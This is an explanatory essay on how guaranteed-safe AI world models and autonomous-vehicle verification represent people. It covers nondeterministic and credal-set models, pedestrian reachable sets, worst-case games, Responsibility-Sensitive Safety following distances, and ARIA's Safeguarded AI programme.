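# Representing people inside formal world models for safety verification

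## What a formal world model has to say about people

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The AI system proposes a plan, and a separate program checks it against a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. The plan goes ahead only if the program proves that it will stay within limits people wrote down beforehand, or calculates a low enough chance that it will not. In a power grid, a hospital or a city street, the surroundings include people, who step off kerbs, turn up the heating and skip doses of medicine, and who can be hurt when a plan goes wrong. Whoever builds the model has to decide how to represent people in it and how much about them to leave out.

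These proposals rely on formal verification, a proof technique from hardware and software engineering. For example, a lift's controller must never let the doors open between floors. A tester would check this by riding the lift a few thousand times. An engineer using formal verification would describe the lift as a set of states (position, door open or shut, which buttons are lit) with rules for moving between them, then prove that no sequence of moves ends with a door open between floors. The proof covers every sequence, including those nobody would think to test, but it applies only to the lift as described. If the description leaves out that a passenger can wedge the door open with a suitcase, a passenger could fall even though the proof is correct.

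Formal verification has worked on real machines. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems including a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

A system's test record can become a poor guide to its safety when people change how they behave around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that defines this family of proposals, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. This suggests that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate assumes other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars,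 and the estimate could then be wrong even though the car hasn't changed. The paper proposes that developers write such assumptions into an explicit model, where a regulator or an outside critic can challenge them.

### The three components

A guaranteed-safe system has a world model (a mathematical description of what may happen after each of the system's actions), a safety specification (a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, or how probable a bad one may be) and a verifier (the procedure that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model). Appendix B of the 2024 paper turns this into a definition. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the AI system, $S$ the set of states the world can be in and $O$ the set of observations the system can make. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$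 for the set of all subsets of $X$. Then:

- A policy $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$ is the system's way of acting. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, it returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$ takes the present state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
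- A safety specification $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, where $\Pi$ and $M$ are the sets of all policies and all world models. The number might be the probability of a collision within an hour.
- A verifier $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$ computes or estimates that number. Its output is a set, such as an interval, because it may only manage to narrow the value down.

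The system counts as guaranteed safe if $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set. For example, if the verifier returns the interval from 0 to 0.0004 for the probability of a collision, and the rule requires a probability below 0.001, the policy passes.

The world model returns a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary probabilistic model would return just one. The set represents uncertainty about the odds themselves. Somebody who rolls a fair die does not know the result but knows the odds, while somebody about to toss a bent coin for the first time does not know the odds either. Philosophers and economists call ignorance of the odds Knightian uncertainty. The set, called a credal set, contains every distribution that the modeller is not prepared to rule out. If it contains exactly one distribution, the modeller claims to know the odds.

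Nondeterminism goes further. The modeller lists the behaviours that are possible and gives them no probabilities at all, so a proof has to hold for each one. (In everyday English "nondeterministic" often means "random". Computer scientists use it for the absence of odds, and so does the paper.)

### Acting, protected and omitted people

No symbol in these formulas stands for a person, so the formulas represent people through the state or the set of possible next steps, if at all.

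An acting person is someone whose choices affect what happens next and are part of the reason $m(s,a)$ contains more than one possibility. A protected person is someone whose condition the specification depends on, so her injury, blood glucose or indoor temperature has to be a variable in $S$ or computable from $S$. An omitted person is someone whose choices and condition are both missing from the model. A pedestrian in front of a car is normally both acting and protected. A passenger asleep on the back seat is only protected. The driver of a lorry two lanes over may be only acting, if the specification counts only the car's own collisions.

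The world model's predictions depend only on the present state and action, which matters more for people than for brakes. A pedestrian who had a near miss yesterday may hesitate today. Either the state must record the near miss, or the set of possible next steps must cover pedestrians with and without one.

The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch give people quite different roles. For self-driving cars, the world model includes the behaviour of other agents and "models of humans and their preferences and objectives". For household robots, the specification requires that no harm comes to humans, but the world model covers home layouts, household tasks and constraints on the robot, not what the people at home might do. A medical diagnosis system gets a model of the human body and of environmental factors. The patient is protected and her physiology is modelled, but her behaviour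 is not, although whether a treatment works depends a good deal on whether she takes it. For a system that plans climate interventions, the specification covers the stability of the climate and the health of the ecosystem but does not mention people. Each sketch is only a few lines long, so a gap may just reflect brevity. Still, the sketches show how easily an engineer who starts from the task can leave out one of the roles people play.

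The definition of a world model allows it to leave people out. The model must cover all potential future effects that are *relevant to the safety specification* and, where feasible, over-approximate them, which means including too many possibilities rather than too few. The paper also says that the model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. This is sensible engineering, since nobody can model everything, but whether the model includes people then depends on what the specification's writer thought of. If the specification for a grid controller mentions only voltages and line currents, a model with no households meets the requirement, and the verifier can return a valid guarantee for a plan that cuts off the heating in a whole street.

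### Why the 2024 paper prefers a list of behaviours to a theory of people

The paper predicts that world models will often have to include human behaviour. It calls it "dubious to presuppose" that anyone can build a model of that behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and adds that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). If that is right, the builder has to choose between a black-box predictor of people that she cannot inspect and a readable model that makes only coarse predictions.

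Nondeterminism keeps the model readable. The builder specifies a class of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every combination of those behaviours. The builder therefore has to describe only what a person could do, which is much easier than predicting what she will do. For example, a model can include the possibility that pedestrians step into the road without a theory of why they do.

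The paper also allows a single system to mix strong and weak world models. It ranks them from level 0, which has no model, through black-box simulators (level 1) and causal models audited by human experts (level 3), to formally verified abstractions of physics (level 4) and specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no model (level 5). It suggests that one might treat a car's sensors at level 5, but that this rigour is out of reach for social phenomena. Such a mixture is probably unavoidable, but if the estimated risk of a collision depends on both the brakes and the pedestrian, a precise model of the brakes does not correct a wrong assumption about the pedestrian. Better physics also does not settle every question about the people being protected. For example, the paper notes that whether a molecule is toxic to someone depends on facts about human cells that one cannot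 deduce from physical law alone.

What a coarse model must not do is leave out something that really happens. The technical term is sound abstraction, a simpler model that still contains every behaviour of the detailed system it stands for. In the paper's notation the detailed system has states $X$ and moves by a rule $f : X \to \Delta X$. The simple model has states $\hat X$ (the paper writes $A$, which here already means actions) and moves by a rule $g : \hat X \to \Delta \hat X$. A relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}(\hat X)$ connects each detailed state with the simple states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

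$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

where one reads the compositions from left to right. Let the detailed system take a step and then simplify the result: whatever comes out must be among the things that come out if one simplifies first and then lets the simple model take its step. The condition runs in one direction only. A sound model of pedestrians may include a leap that no pedestrian ever makes, and the price is a false alarm. It may not exclude one that some pedestrian does make.

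An engineer can sometimes prove this condition for a machine because she has a detailed description of the machine to use as $f$. No such description exists for a person, so the claim that a list of human behaviours is sound is an empirical premise of the proof.

One worry is that the world, and especially the people in it, may be too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee in proportion to what the modeller does not know. Second, if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit.

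The reply from dangerous AI is weaker than it seems when applied to people. An AI system that could manipulate a whole society would show that people can be predicted accurately, but not that a human auditor could read the predictor, and the same paper expresses doubt that one could. The reply about explicit assumptions is stronger, because a critic can examine a list of behaviours and point out what is missing.

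### One pedestrian, one step

A small example shows the effect of each choice. A car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and the car's planned action is to drive on. The probability of a collision is 0 if she waits and 0.02 if she crosses, because the car's detector or brakes sometimes respond too late.

Under nondeterminism the world model contains two possibilities, waiting and crossing, without odds. The verifier has to take the worse one:

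$$\max(0,\ 0.02) = 0.02.$$

Now suppose that the modeller assumes a 10% chance of crossing. The two possibilities merge into one distribution, and the result is an average:

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002.$$

The second figure is ten times smaller solely because of the 10% crossing rate. Someone may have estimated that rate by counting pedestrians at a similar crossing on a weekday morning. If the car later passes a school at the end of lessons and 40% of the children cross, the true risk is 0.008, four times the figure on the certificate. The 0.02 figure would still hold because it applies to any crossing rate.

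A credal set lies between giving exact odds and giving none. If the modeller says only that the chance of crossing is between 5% and 30%, the risk is between 0.001 and 0.006, and the verifier reports 0.006. Widening the range to 0–100% raises the bound to 0.02 again, because for a one-step probability like this one, allowing every mixture of two behaviours gives the same worst case as listing them without odds.

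Suppose that the specification allows a risk of at most 0.01. The plan fails under nondeterminism but passes with the assumed crossing probability of 10%. It passes for any crossing probability $p$ up to one half, because $0.02p \le 0.01$ exactly when $p \le 0.5$. This threshold is more useful than either bound, because the safety engineer only has to defend the claim that pedestrians at this spot cross at most half of the time, which is much weaker than the 10% assumption.

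The gap between the bounds grows with repetition. Over 100 such encounters, with collisions independent of each other once the pedestrian's behaviour is fixed, the worst-case probability of at least one collision is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, about 0.87. With the 10% assumption, applied independently each time, it is $1 - 0.998^{100}$, about 0.18. The higher figure applies if somebody steps out in front of the car every time. An operator who insists on a proof for that case will have to slow the car at every kerb, and whether that is too cautious depends on the street.

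Nondeterminism removes assumptions about how often the pedestrian does each thing, but it still requires the list of her possible behaviours to be complete. Suppose there is a third behaviour, in which she crosses, drops her phone and turns back for it, with a collision probability of 0.1. The bound of 0.02 is then false, and more careful verification would not have revealed the error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors of this general kind. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$, that lower bound is about 0.37. A guarantee over a long period therefore requires either a list that people very rarely depart from, or a run-time monitor that detects when they do and a simpler backup controller that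 can take over.

### Safeguarded AI and its retreat from applications with people

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, has backed an attempt to build this machinery with £59 million. People were well within the original scope of the programme, Safeguarded AI. A 2024 ARIA notice listed energy systems, infectious disease and robots in human environments among the applications under consideration. According to Ammann's summary of the original thesis from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Its success was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA's (2024) call for application teams offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned £8.4 million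 for a second.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had received application funding by April 2025. Several of the projects have people in or near the model. Oxford's SAGEflex is about coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Great Britain's grid. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to control their own devices while working together. Householders are acting people here, since they decide when to drive and how warm to keep the house. Whether they are also protected people depends on the safety specifications the team set out to develop. The university's announcement mentions devices, grid operators and customers' bills.

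The University of York received £460,000 to study, in simulated environments, how advanced AI models could safely form part of an automated driving system. It cites the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road, to illustrate how hard road conditions are to predict. The start-up HASH studied the supply of medicines, holding more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals about operations, decisions and safety criteria. Its team then worked with Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers to turn the processes into mathematical models. Asking people how they decide probably produces a better list of behaviours than relying on an engineer's imagination. However, such a model represents the patients who wait for the medicines less directly than it represents the planners.

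The programme changed course in November 2025. David Dalrymple, its director at the time and the first author of the 2024 paper, explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI systems had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in paying a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning part of the workflow. ARIA cancelled that strand, worth £18 million, and focused on a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He preferred such targets partly because the programme has to make an impact sooner, with less time before AI changes society, and feedback loops in information technology are much faster. He also wanted a toolkit that lets people oversee AI systems well as they come to carry out long research and development tasks on their own.

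ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would drop the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or advises on physical processes. The first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* entry lists an end date of 30 November 2027 for a project with the drug company AstraZeneca.

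The new thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Energy, transport and medical devices come later, as the tools mature, and robotics in human environments now appears only in an appendix of possible domains. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a rolling call for cybersecurity only, which opened on 4 September 2026, and the agency is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The underlying theory has kept its wider scope, and ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists the theory teams' task as representing different sources of uncertainty and soundly over-approximating a wide range of domains.

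Cybersecurity still involves people, but it makes them easier to model. The current call is for proofs under clearly stated threat models, which specify what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker's choices are treated as nondeterministic, so nobody has to estimate how often she will choose the most damaging option. It is reasonable to assume that she always will. Employees act too, and the proof covers one who reads her password to a stranger over the telephone only if the threat model includes her.

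## Worst-case bounds on what people can do

A pedestrian at a kerb can wait, set off at any angle, speed up, stop halfway or turn back, so nobody can list all her possible movements. Engineers who verify self-driving cars instead assume a top speed and a maximum acceleration for her, compute every place she could reach within those limits, and accept a plan only if the car stays out of all of them. The positions and speeds she could have at a given time are called her reachable set.

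The model is nondeterministic, so it assigns no probabilities to the movements within the limits. Althoff and Magdici chose this approach for traffic in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* because a collision probability cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer consider it unsafe to ignore even a disturbance with a probability of 5%, because it may still occur during a long drive.

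### Where a pedestrian could be in two seconds

Write $s$ for the pedestrian's state, meaning her position and velocity, and $u$ for her acceleration, which she chooses. Her state changes according to $\dot s = f(s,u)$. The modeller picks a set $S_0$ of states she might be in now (a set, because sensors are imprecise), a set $U$ of accelerations she is capable of and a set $S_{\text{ok}}$ of states she will stay within, such as speeds below some maximum. Her reachable set at time $t$ is then

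$$R(t) = \{\, s(t) \;:\; s(0) \in S_0,\ \ u(\tau) \in U \ \text{and}\ s(\tau) \in S_{\text{ok}} \ \text{for all } \tau \le t \,\}.$$

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, suggest default limits for a pedestrian of 1 m/s² on acceleration and 2 m/s on speed. If she starts from rest, the positions she can reach form a disc. Its radius in metres is $\tfrac12 t^2$ after $t$ seconds until she reaches top speed at two seconds, and then grows by 2 m every second, so it is 0.5 m after one second, 2 m after two and 4 m after three. If she is already walking, the centre of the disc moves with her, and the speed limit rules out the positions farthest ahead.

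Exact reachable sets are often hard to compute, so Koschi and Althoff use several crude approximations. One model limits only acceleration, another limits only speed, and each gives a set that is too large. Their overlap is smaller, and it still contains everything the person could do under the assumptions because each set does. They also compute the sets for whole intervals of time, because a check at 1.0 and 1.1 seconds would miss a collision at 1.05.

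The verifier compares these sets with the road surface that the car will occupy in each interval, and it rejects the plan if they touch. Suppose a car 4.5 m long is driving at 10 m/s, and the pedestrian stands 2 m from the edge of the strip it will cover. Her body extends 0.25 m from its centre, so she needs 1.87 seconds to touch the strip. The car can get past her in that time if its front is no more than about 14 m short of her. If it brakes instead, with half a second to respond and a deceleration of 8 m/s², it stops in 11.25 m. Because the stopping distance is less than 14 m, at least one of the two plans passes at any distance.

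If we change only the model's limit on her acceleration, raising it to 2 m/s², the value Koschi and Althoff used for tests in a car park, she can touch the strip after 1.38 seconds. The car can then drive past only if it is within about 9 m. To stop clear of her it needs about 13 m, since she could walk up the road towards it while it brakes. At 11 m neither plan is acceptable, so the car has to slow down before it gets that close.

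### Traffic rules and the people who break them

If a model restricts other drivers only by physical limits, it leaves an automated car very little room on the road. An oncoming car could cross the centre line within a second, and if the model includes that possibility, no car can ever pass another on a country lane. Set-based prediction, developed by Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, therefore also removes most illegal movements from the set of movements that other vehicles might make. In Koschi and Althoff's version, vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s², drive at no more than 1.2 times the speed limit and do not reverse. They keep to lanes that run in their direction, give way where they must, and do not cut in directly in front of the automated car. If the modeller forgets a traffic rule, the set is merely larger than it needs to be.

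The model also includes people the car cannot see. Wherever a lane or footpath enters the car's field of view, the program places a "phantom" road user who may be about to appear at any permitted speed. In a simulated Munich junction, this produced three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* offers a way to rule some of them out. If the car saw that a side street was empty a moment ago, a fast vehicle cannot be just out of view there now, so the car can drive faster without losing the guarantee.

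Some people speed, reverse or walk where they should not. Koschi and Althoff deal with them one at a time. If the automated car measures a driver at 1.5 times the speed limit, it raises the limit it assumes for him to 1.6 times. If it sees him on the wrong side of the road, it stops assuming he will keep to his lane. His reachable set then grows, and the area where the automated car may drive shrinks, as CommonRoad's *SPOT* page explains for the group's software. The adjustment comes only after the offence, so the model predicts that a driver will stop at a red light until he starts to run it, and by then the automated car may have entered the junction.

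Koschi, Pek and colleagues extended set-based prediction to pedestrians, and in earlier checks against recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians the predicted sets always contained the real movements. On public roads, however, people sometimes broke the prediction's assumptions. On 13 March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives of 17 km each between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The program had to raise the acceleration limit in 0.03% of cases for motor vehicles and 6.91% of cases for pedestrians. It had to raise the pedestrians' speed limit in 5.83% of cases, to 3.39 m/s on average and 6.78 m/s at most. In 31% of cases for cyclists, it dropped the assumption that they stay on their permitted part of the road.

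Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these violations to noisy measurements and gaps in the map, and only some to people who broke the rules. The cause makes little difference to the proof, because a set that omits the pedestrian's measured position is wrong whether she or the sensor is at fault. The limits also fitted pedestrians much less well than motor vehicles, which is awkward because pedestrians are far easier to injure. Because the authorities had not approved automated driving for these tests, the planner computed its routes afterwards from the recordings. It found a safe route in all but a few situations, so the sets usually leave room to drive. The experiment could not show how other people would have reacted if the car had driven those routes.

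More recent work applies the same check to less predictable planners. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose the driving manoeuvre and set-based prediction to verify it. A verified manoeuvre is free of collisions however other road users move, provided they follow the assumed traffic rules. This guarantee does not depend on the language model being reliable.

### The person as an opponent in a game

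A reachable set treats the car's plan as fixed. This can be too strict, because a car can watch what a person does and respond. For example, a robot may have to pass someone in a corridor who will step left or right a second before it passes her. A plan that fixes the robot's side in advance fails if she steps to that side, but waiting to see where she steps and then taking the free side works either way.

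To prove that such a policy is safe, engineers describe the encounter as a game in which the controller tries to keep danger low and the person tries to raise it. Let $g(x)$ measure the danger in state $x$, for example the required clearance minus the actual distance, so that it is positive when the two are too close. Let $u$ be the controller's move, $d$ the person's and $f(x,u,d)$ the state that results. The worst danger that the controller has to accept over $N$ steps follows by working backwards from the last one:

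$$V_N(x) = g(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \max\Big\{ g(x),\ \min_{u}\,\max_{d}\ V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

At each step the controller picks the move with the mildest worst outcome, and the person then responds in the way that causes that outcome. Because of the outer maximum, an early collision still counts even if the two have moved apart by the end. A state $x$ is safe if $V_0(x) \le 0$. In continuous time, the rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

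In *DualShield* (2026), an automated car plays this game against a human-driven one. The automated car maximises the smallest distance between them, which is the same game with the sign reversed. The solution identifies the states from which the automated car cannot prevent a collision if the other driver manoeuvres in the worst possible way. This bound is tighter than those from many forward predictions because it accounts for how each side can respond to the other.

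Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe the opponent in such games as a "virtual" human adversary. Nobody expects drivers to try to crash, but a controller that can cope with one who does can also cope with one who is distracted, drunk or unlucky, provided that the driver stays within the limits set by the operational design domain, the written conditions under which the system is supposed to work. For aircraft collision avoidance, these limits include how much thrust each plane can apply. Bajcsy and Fisac note that without good models of people, the safest choice has been a rigidly pessimistic one, which often makes machines too cautious even in ordinary encounters.

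Computing $V$ is also difficult. A table with 100 values for each of three variables has a million entries. Adding a pedestrian, with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, increases that to $10^{14}$. Researchers now often approximate $V$ with neural networks, which handle more variables but require a separate proof that the approximation is good enough.

The game also covers only the danger its designer put into $g$. In *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026), the safe region of a three-variable game between a car and a cyclist included some states where the car was close to the cyclist but much slower. A cyclist would still feel threatened in those states, so the researchers changed the model of the cyclist's input until the unsafe region included them.

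### A safe following distance

When one car follows another, the most common encounter on the road, a formula can replace both the growing set and the game. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua derived it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

The front car travels at $v_f$, and its driver suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and takes time $\rho$ to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at $a$ throughout that time. After that, it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

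While responding, the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. From that speed it needs a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / (2b_{\min})$ to stop. The front car covers $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before it stops. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ \ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

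Comparing the stopping points is enough because the model assumes that the rear car may brake more gently than the front one. Once both cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. So the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear driver takes 1 s to respond, accelerates by at most 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, the rear car covers 21.5 m during the response time, reaches 23 m/s, and needs another 66.1 m to stop, for a total of 87.6 m. If the front driver brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the front car covers at least 25 m, so the safe distance is 62.6 m. If the limit is 6 m/s², the front car covers at least 33.3 m, and the safe distance falls to 54.3 m. The last column below shows how many cars could pass a point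 in one lane each hour if every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front driver | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 54.3 m | 1,225 |
| 8 m/s² | 62.6 m | 1,073 |
| 10 m/s² | 67.6 m | 998 |
| No limit | 87.6 m | 782 |

The guarantee thus depends on how hard the driver in front brakes. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 54.3 m because its designers assumed the front car would brake at no more than 6 m/s², but the driver in front brakes at 8 m/s². With its own worst-case response, the rear car hits the front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the proof breaks if the front car brakes harder than assumed. The assumption can fail even when the driver does nothing unusual, because a car that runs into a fallen tree stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

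Much of the distance comes from conservative assumptions about the rear car. If it never accelerates while responding and always brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance behind a driver who brakes no harder than that is only 20 m. Both assumptions are about a machine, so its maker can test them on a track. Better brakes can therefore offset much of the extra distance that caution about other drivers requires.

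Besides keeping a safe distance, the rear car must follow what RSS calls the proper response. When the gap becomes too small, it must start braking within $\rho$ and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. The rear car starts from a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response prevents a collision. The car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest one, which keeps the computation manageable in dense traffic.

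*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that it prevents collisions along the lane. Machine checking rules out mistakes in the algebra, but the proof still relies on RSS's assumption about how hard the front driver can brake.

### Which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters because they define what one driver may assume about another, but few regulators have done so. In slides on its then forthcoming standard IEEE 2846, the engineers' association IEEE (2022) cited only two such assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping classed braking of more than 5 m/s² by the system as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 67.6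 m in the table.

IEEE 2846 lists the limits developers must consider. For a car behind another vehicle, these include how hard that vehicle can brake. For a crossing pedestrian, they include her speed, how quickly she can change direction and her response time. The limits must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The slides give the limits as symbols without numbers. A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes how to find values and validate them for a particular scenario.

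One way to find values is to film traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to extract limits from recordings of road users. Such measurements help, but they do not determine which limit to choose. IEEE's slides list pedestrian speeds from the literature: about 1.5 m/s on average for walking, up to 4 m/s for jogging, up to 4.6 m/s in one study of jaywalkers, and 12.4 m/s for the fastest runner. A car that assumes a limit of 12.4 m/s will hardly move, while one that assumes 2 m/s can drive through a town but will be wrong about a child who runs after a ball.

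A worst-case proof therefore still depends on frequencies. The proof itself uses no probabilities, but someone has decided that behaviour beyond the limit is too rare to count, and the word "credible" does not specify how rare. Fulton and Platzer's objection to ignoring a 5% disturbance applies to this decision as much as to the calculation that follows it.

RSS uses blame to settle who bears the remaining risk. It formalises the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and aims to ensure that the automated car never *causes* an accident. Koschi and Althoff call the same goal "legal safety". Both groups point out that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it. The specification therefore limits the accidents that are the car's fault, not the number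 of people it injures. Somebody who moves faster than the model allows bears the physical risk, and often the blame as well. Children and joggers exceed a walking-pace limit more often than other people, so they bear more of the risk.

RSS softens this with a rule that, whoever is at fault, a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. According to IEEE's *WG* page, the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Errors in perception and prediction are outside its scope.

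### When no plan is acceptable

If the limits are very wide, a robot's planner can classify every way forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough, and the robot then stops where it is. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

It is easy to reproduce with the pedestrian's disc. Two people stand 4 m apart, each with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a maximum speed of 2 m/s. After two seconds, their discs have a radius of 2 m and meet in the middle. A robot that needs longer than that to pass between them will never find an acceptable path there, even if neither person will move for ten minutes.

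Freezing can itself be dangerous. According to *Don't double it* (2026), worst-case assumptions about hidden road users can lead to deadlock in dense traffic and make an automated car unpredictable to the drivers around it. A driver who does not expect a car to stop in an empty lane may run into it, and a model that includes only collisions caused by the automated car leaves out this risk.

One response is to check only a short time ahead. The disc that a standing pedestrian could reach is 16 times as large after two seconds as after one, so a verifier that looks 1.6 seconds ahead finds far more free space than one that looks five seconds ahead. The car then repeats the check many times a second with fresh measurements. These short checks are not enough to ensure safety, because a car can be safe for 1.6 seconds and still be unable to avoid a crash afterwards. Koschi and Althoff therefore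 add a braking manoeuvre to the end of each plan, and the verifier must approve the plan and the manoeuvre together. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the last approved one, which ends at a standstill.

A test in November 2018 applied this method to a self-driving BMW in a car park. The car drove at 2 m/s along a fixed path that took no account of pedestrians. When a man stood in the way, the verifier could not approve a new plan, and the car braked to a stop in front of him. It continued after he walked off a few seconds later. The method guarantees that the car is stationary if a collision happens, so a person can still walk into it. That guarantee is sensible at 2 m/s in a car park, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. In tests on public roads, when the vehicle was moving too fast to stop within the three-second horizon, its plan had to end at a safe distance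 from other vehicles instead.

A stopping manoeuvre makes freezing safe but does not prevent it. A specification can also require the controller to make progress. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a version of the game in which the controller must reach a target without entering the unsafe set, whatever the disturbance. In a crowd, though, such a controller may not exist if the limits on what people can do are wide.

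The remaining option is to narrow the set, mostly by using traffic rules. The few road situations in which Koschi and Althoff's planner found no safe route show how much it depends on these rules. In one, the program had no information about who had priority, so it had to allow for an oncoming car turning across the BMW's lane. The map also lacked a lane for a nearby cyclist, whose set then spread in all directions. With priority data, the prediction would have excluded the oncoming car's turn. Each rule that gives the car more room also adds an assumption to the proof, which can fail if somebody ignores the rule. Pavements and shopping centres have few such rules, so a designer there has to count on people to make room for the robot, which means predicting what they will probably do.

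### What caution costs a robot

This trade-off has existed for years in factories, where international safety rules give robots two ways to work near people (*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025). Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot stays far enough away to stop before contact. Under power and force limiting, it may touch someone, but only with too little energy to exceed a threshold for that part of the body.

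The separation distance resembles the RSS formula. It adds up how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and margins for sensing errors. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s, the person's movement accounts for 18 cm of a total of roughly 35 cm. At twice the speed, it would account for 37 cm. The paper also reports how long the robot was closer than the required distance in five experiments with different participants. A controller that pushed back harder against fast hands reduced that time. This is useful engineering, but the robot still came too close at times, so the controller does not guarantee the separation distance.

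Separation rules significantly increase robots' cycle times, according to *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which also notes that integrators have to enlarge the minimum distances further to allow for their sensors. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, trace some of the unnecessary halts to the assumption that a person keeps moving at constant speed. They used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop. On an industrial robot arm, the better of their two methods strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other. Both methods are cautious, so this figure does not measure how much either loses compared with a robot that ignores people.

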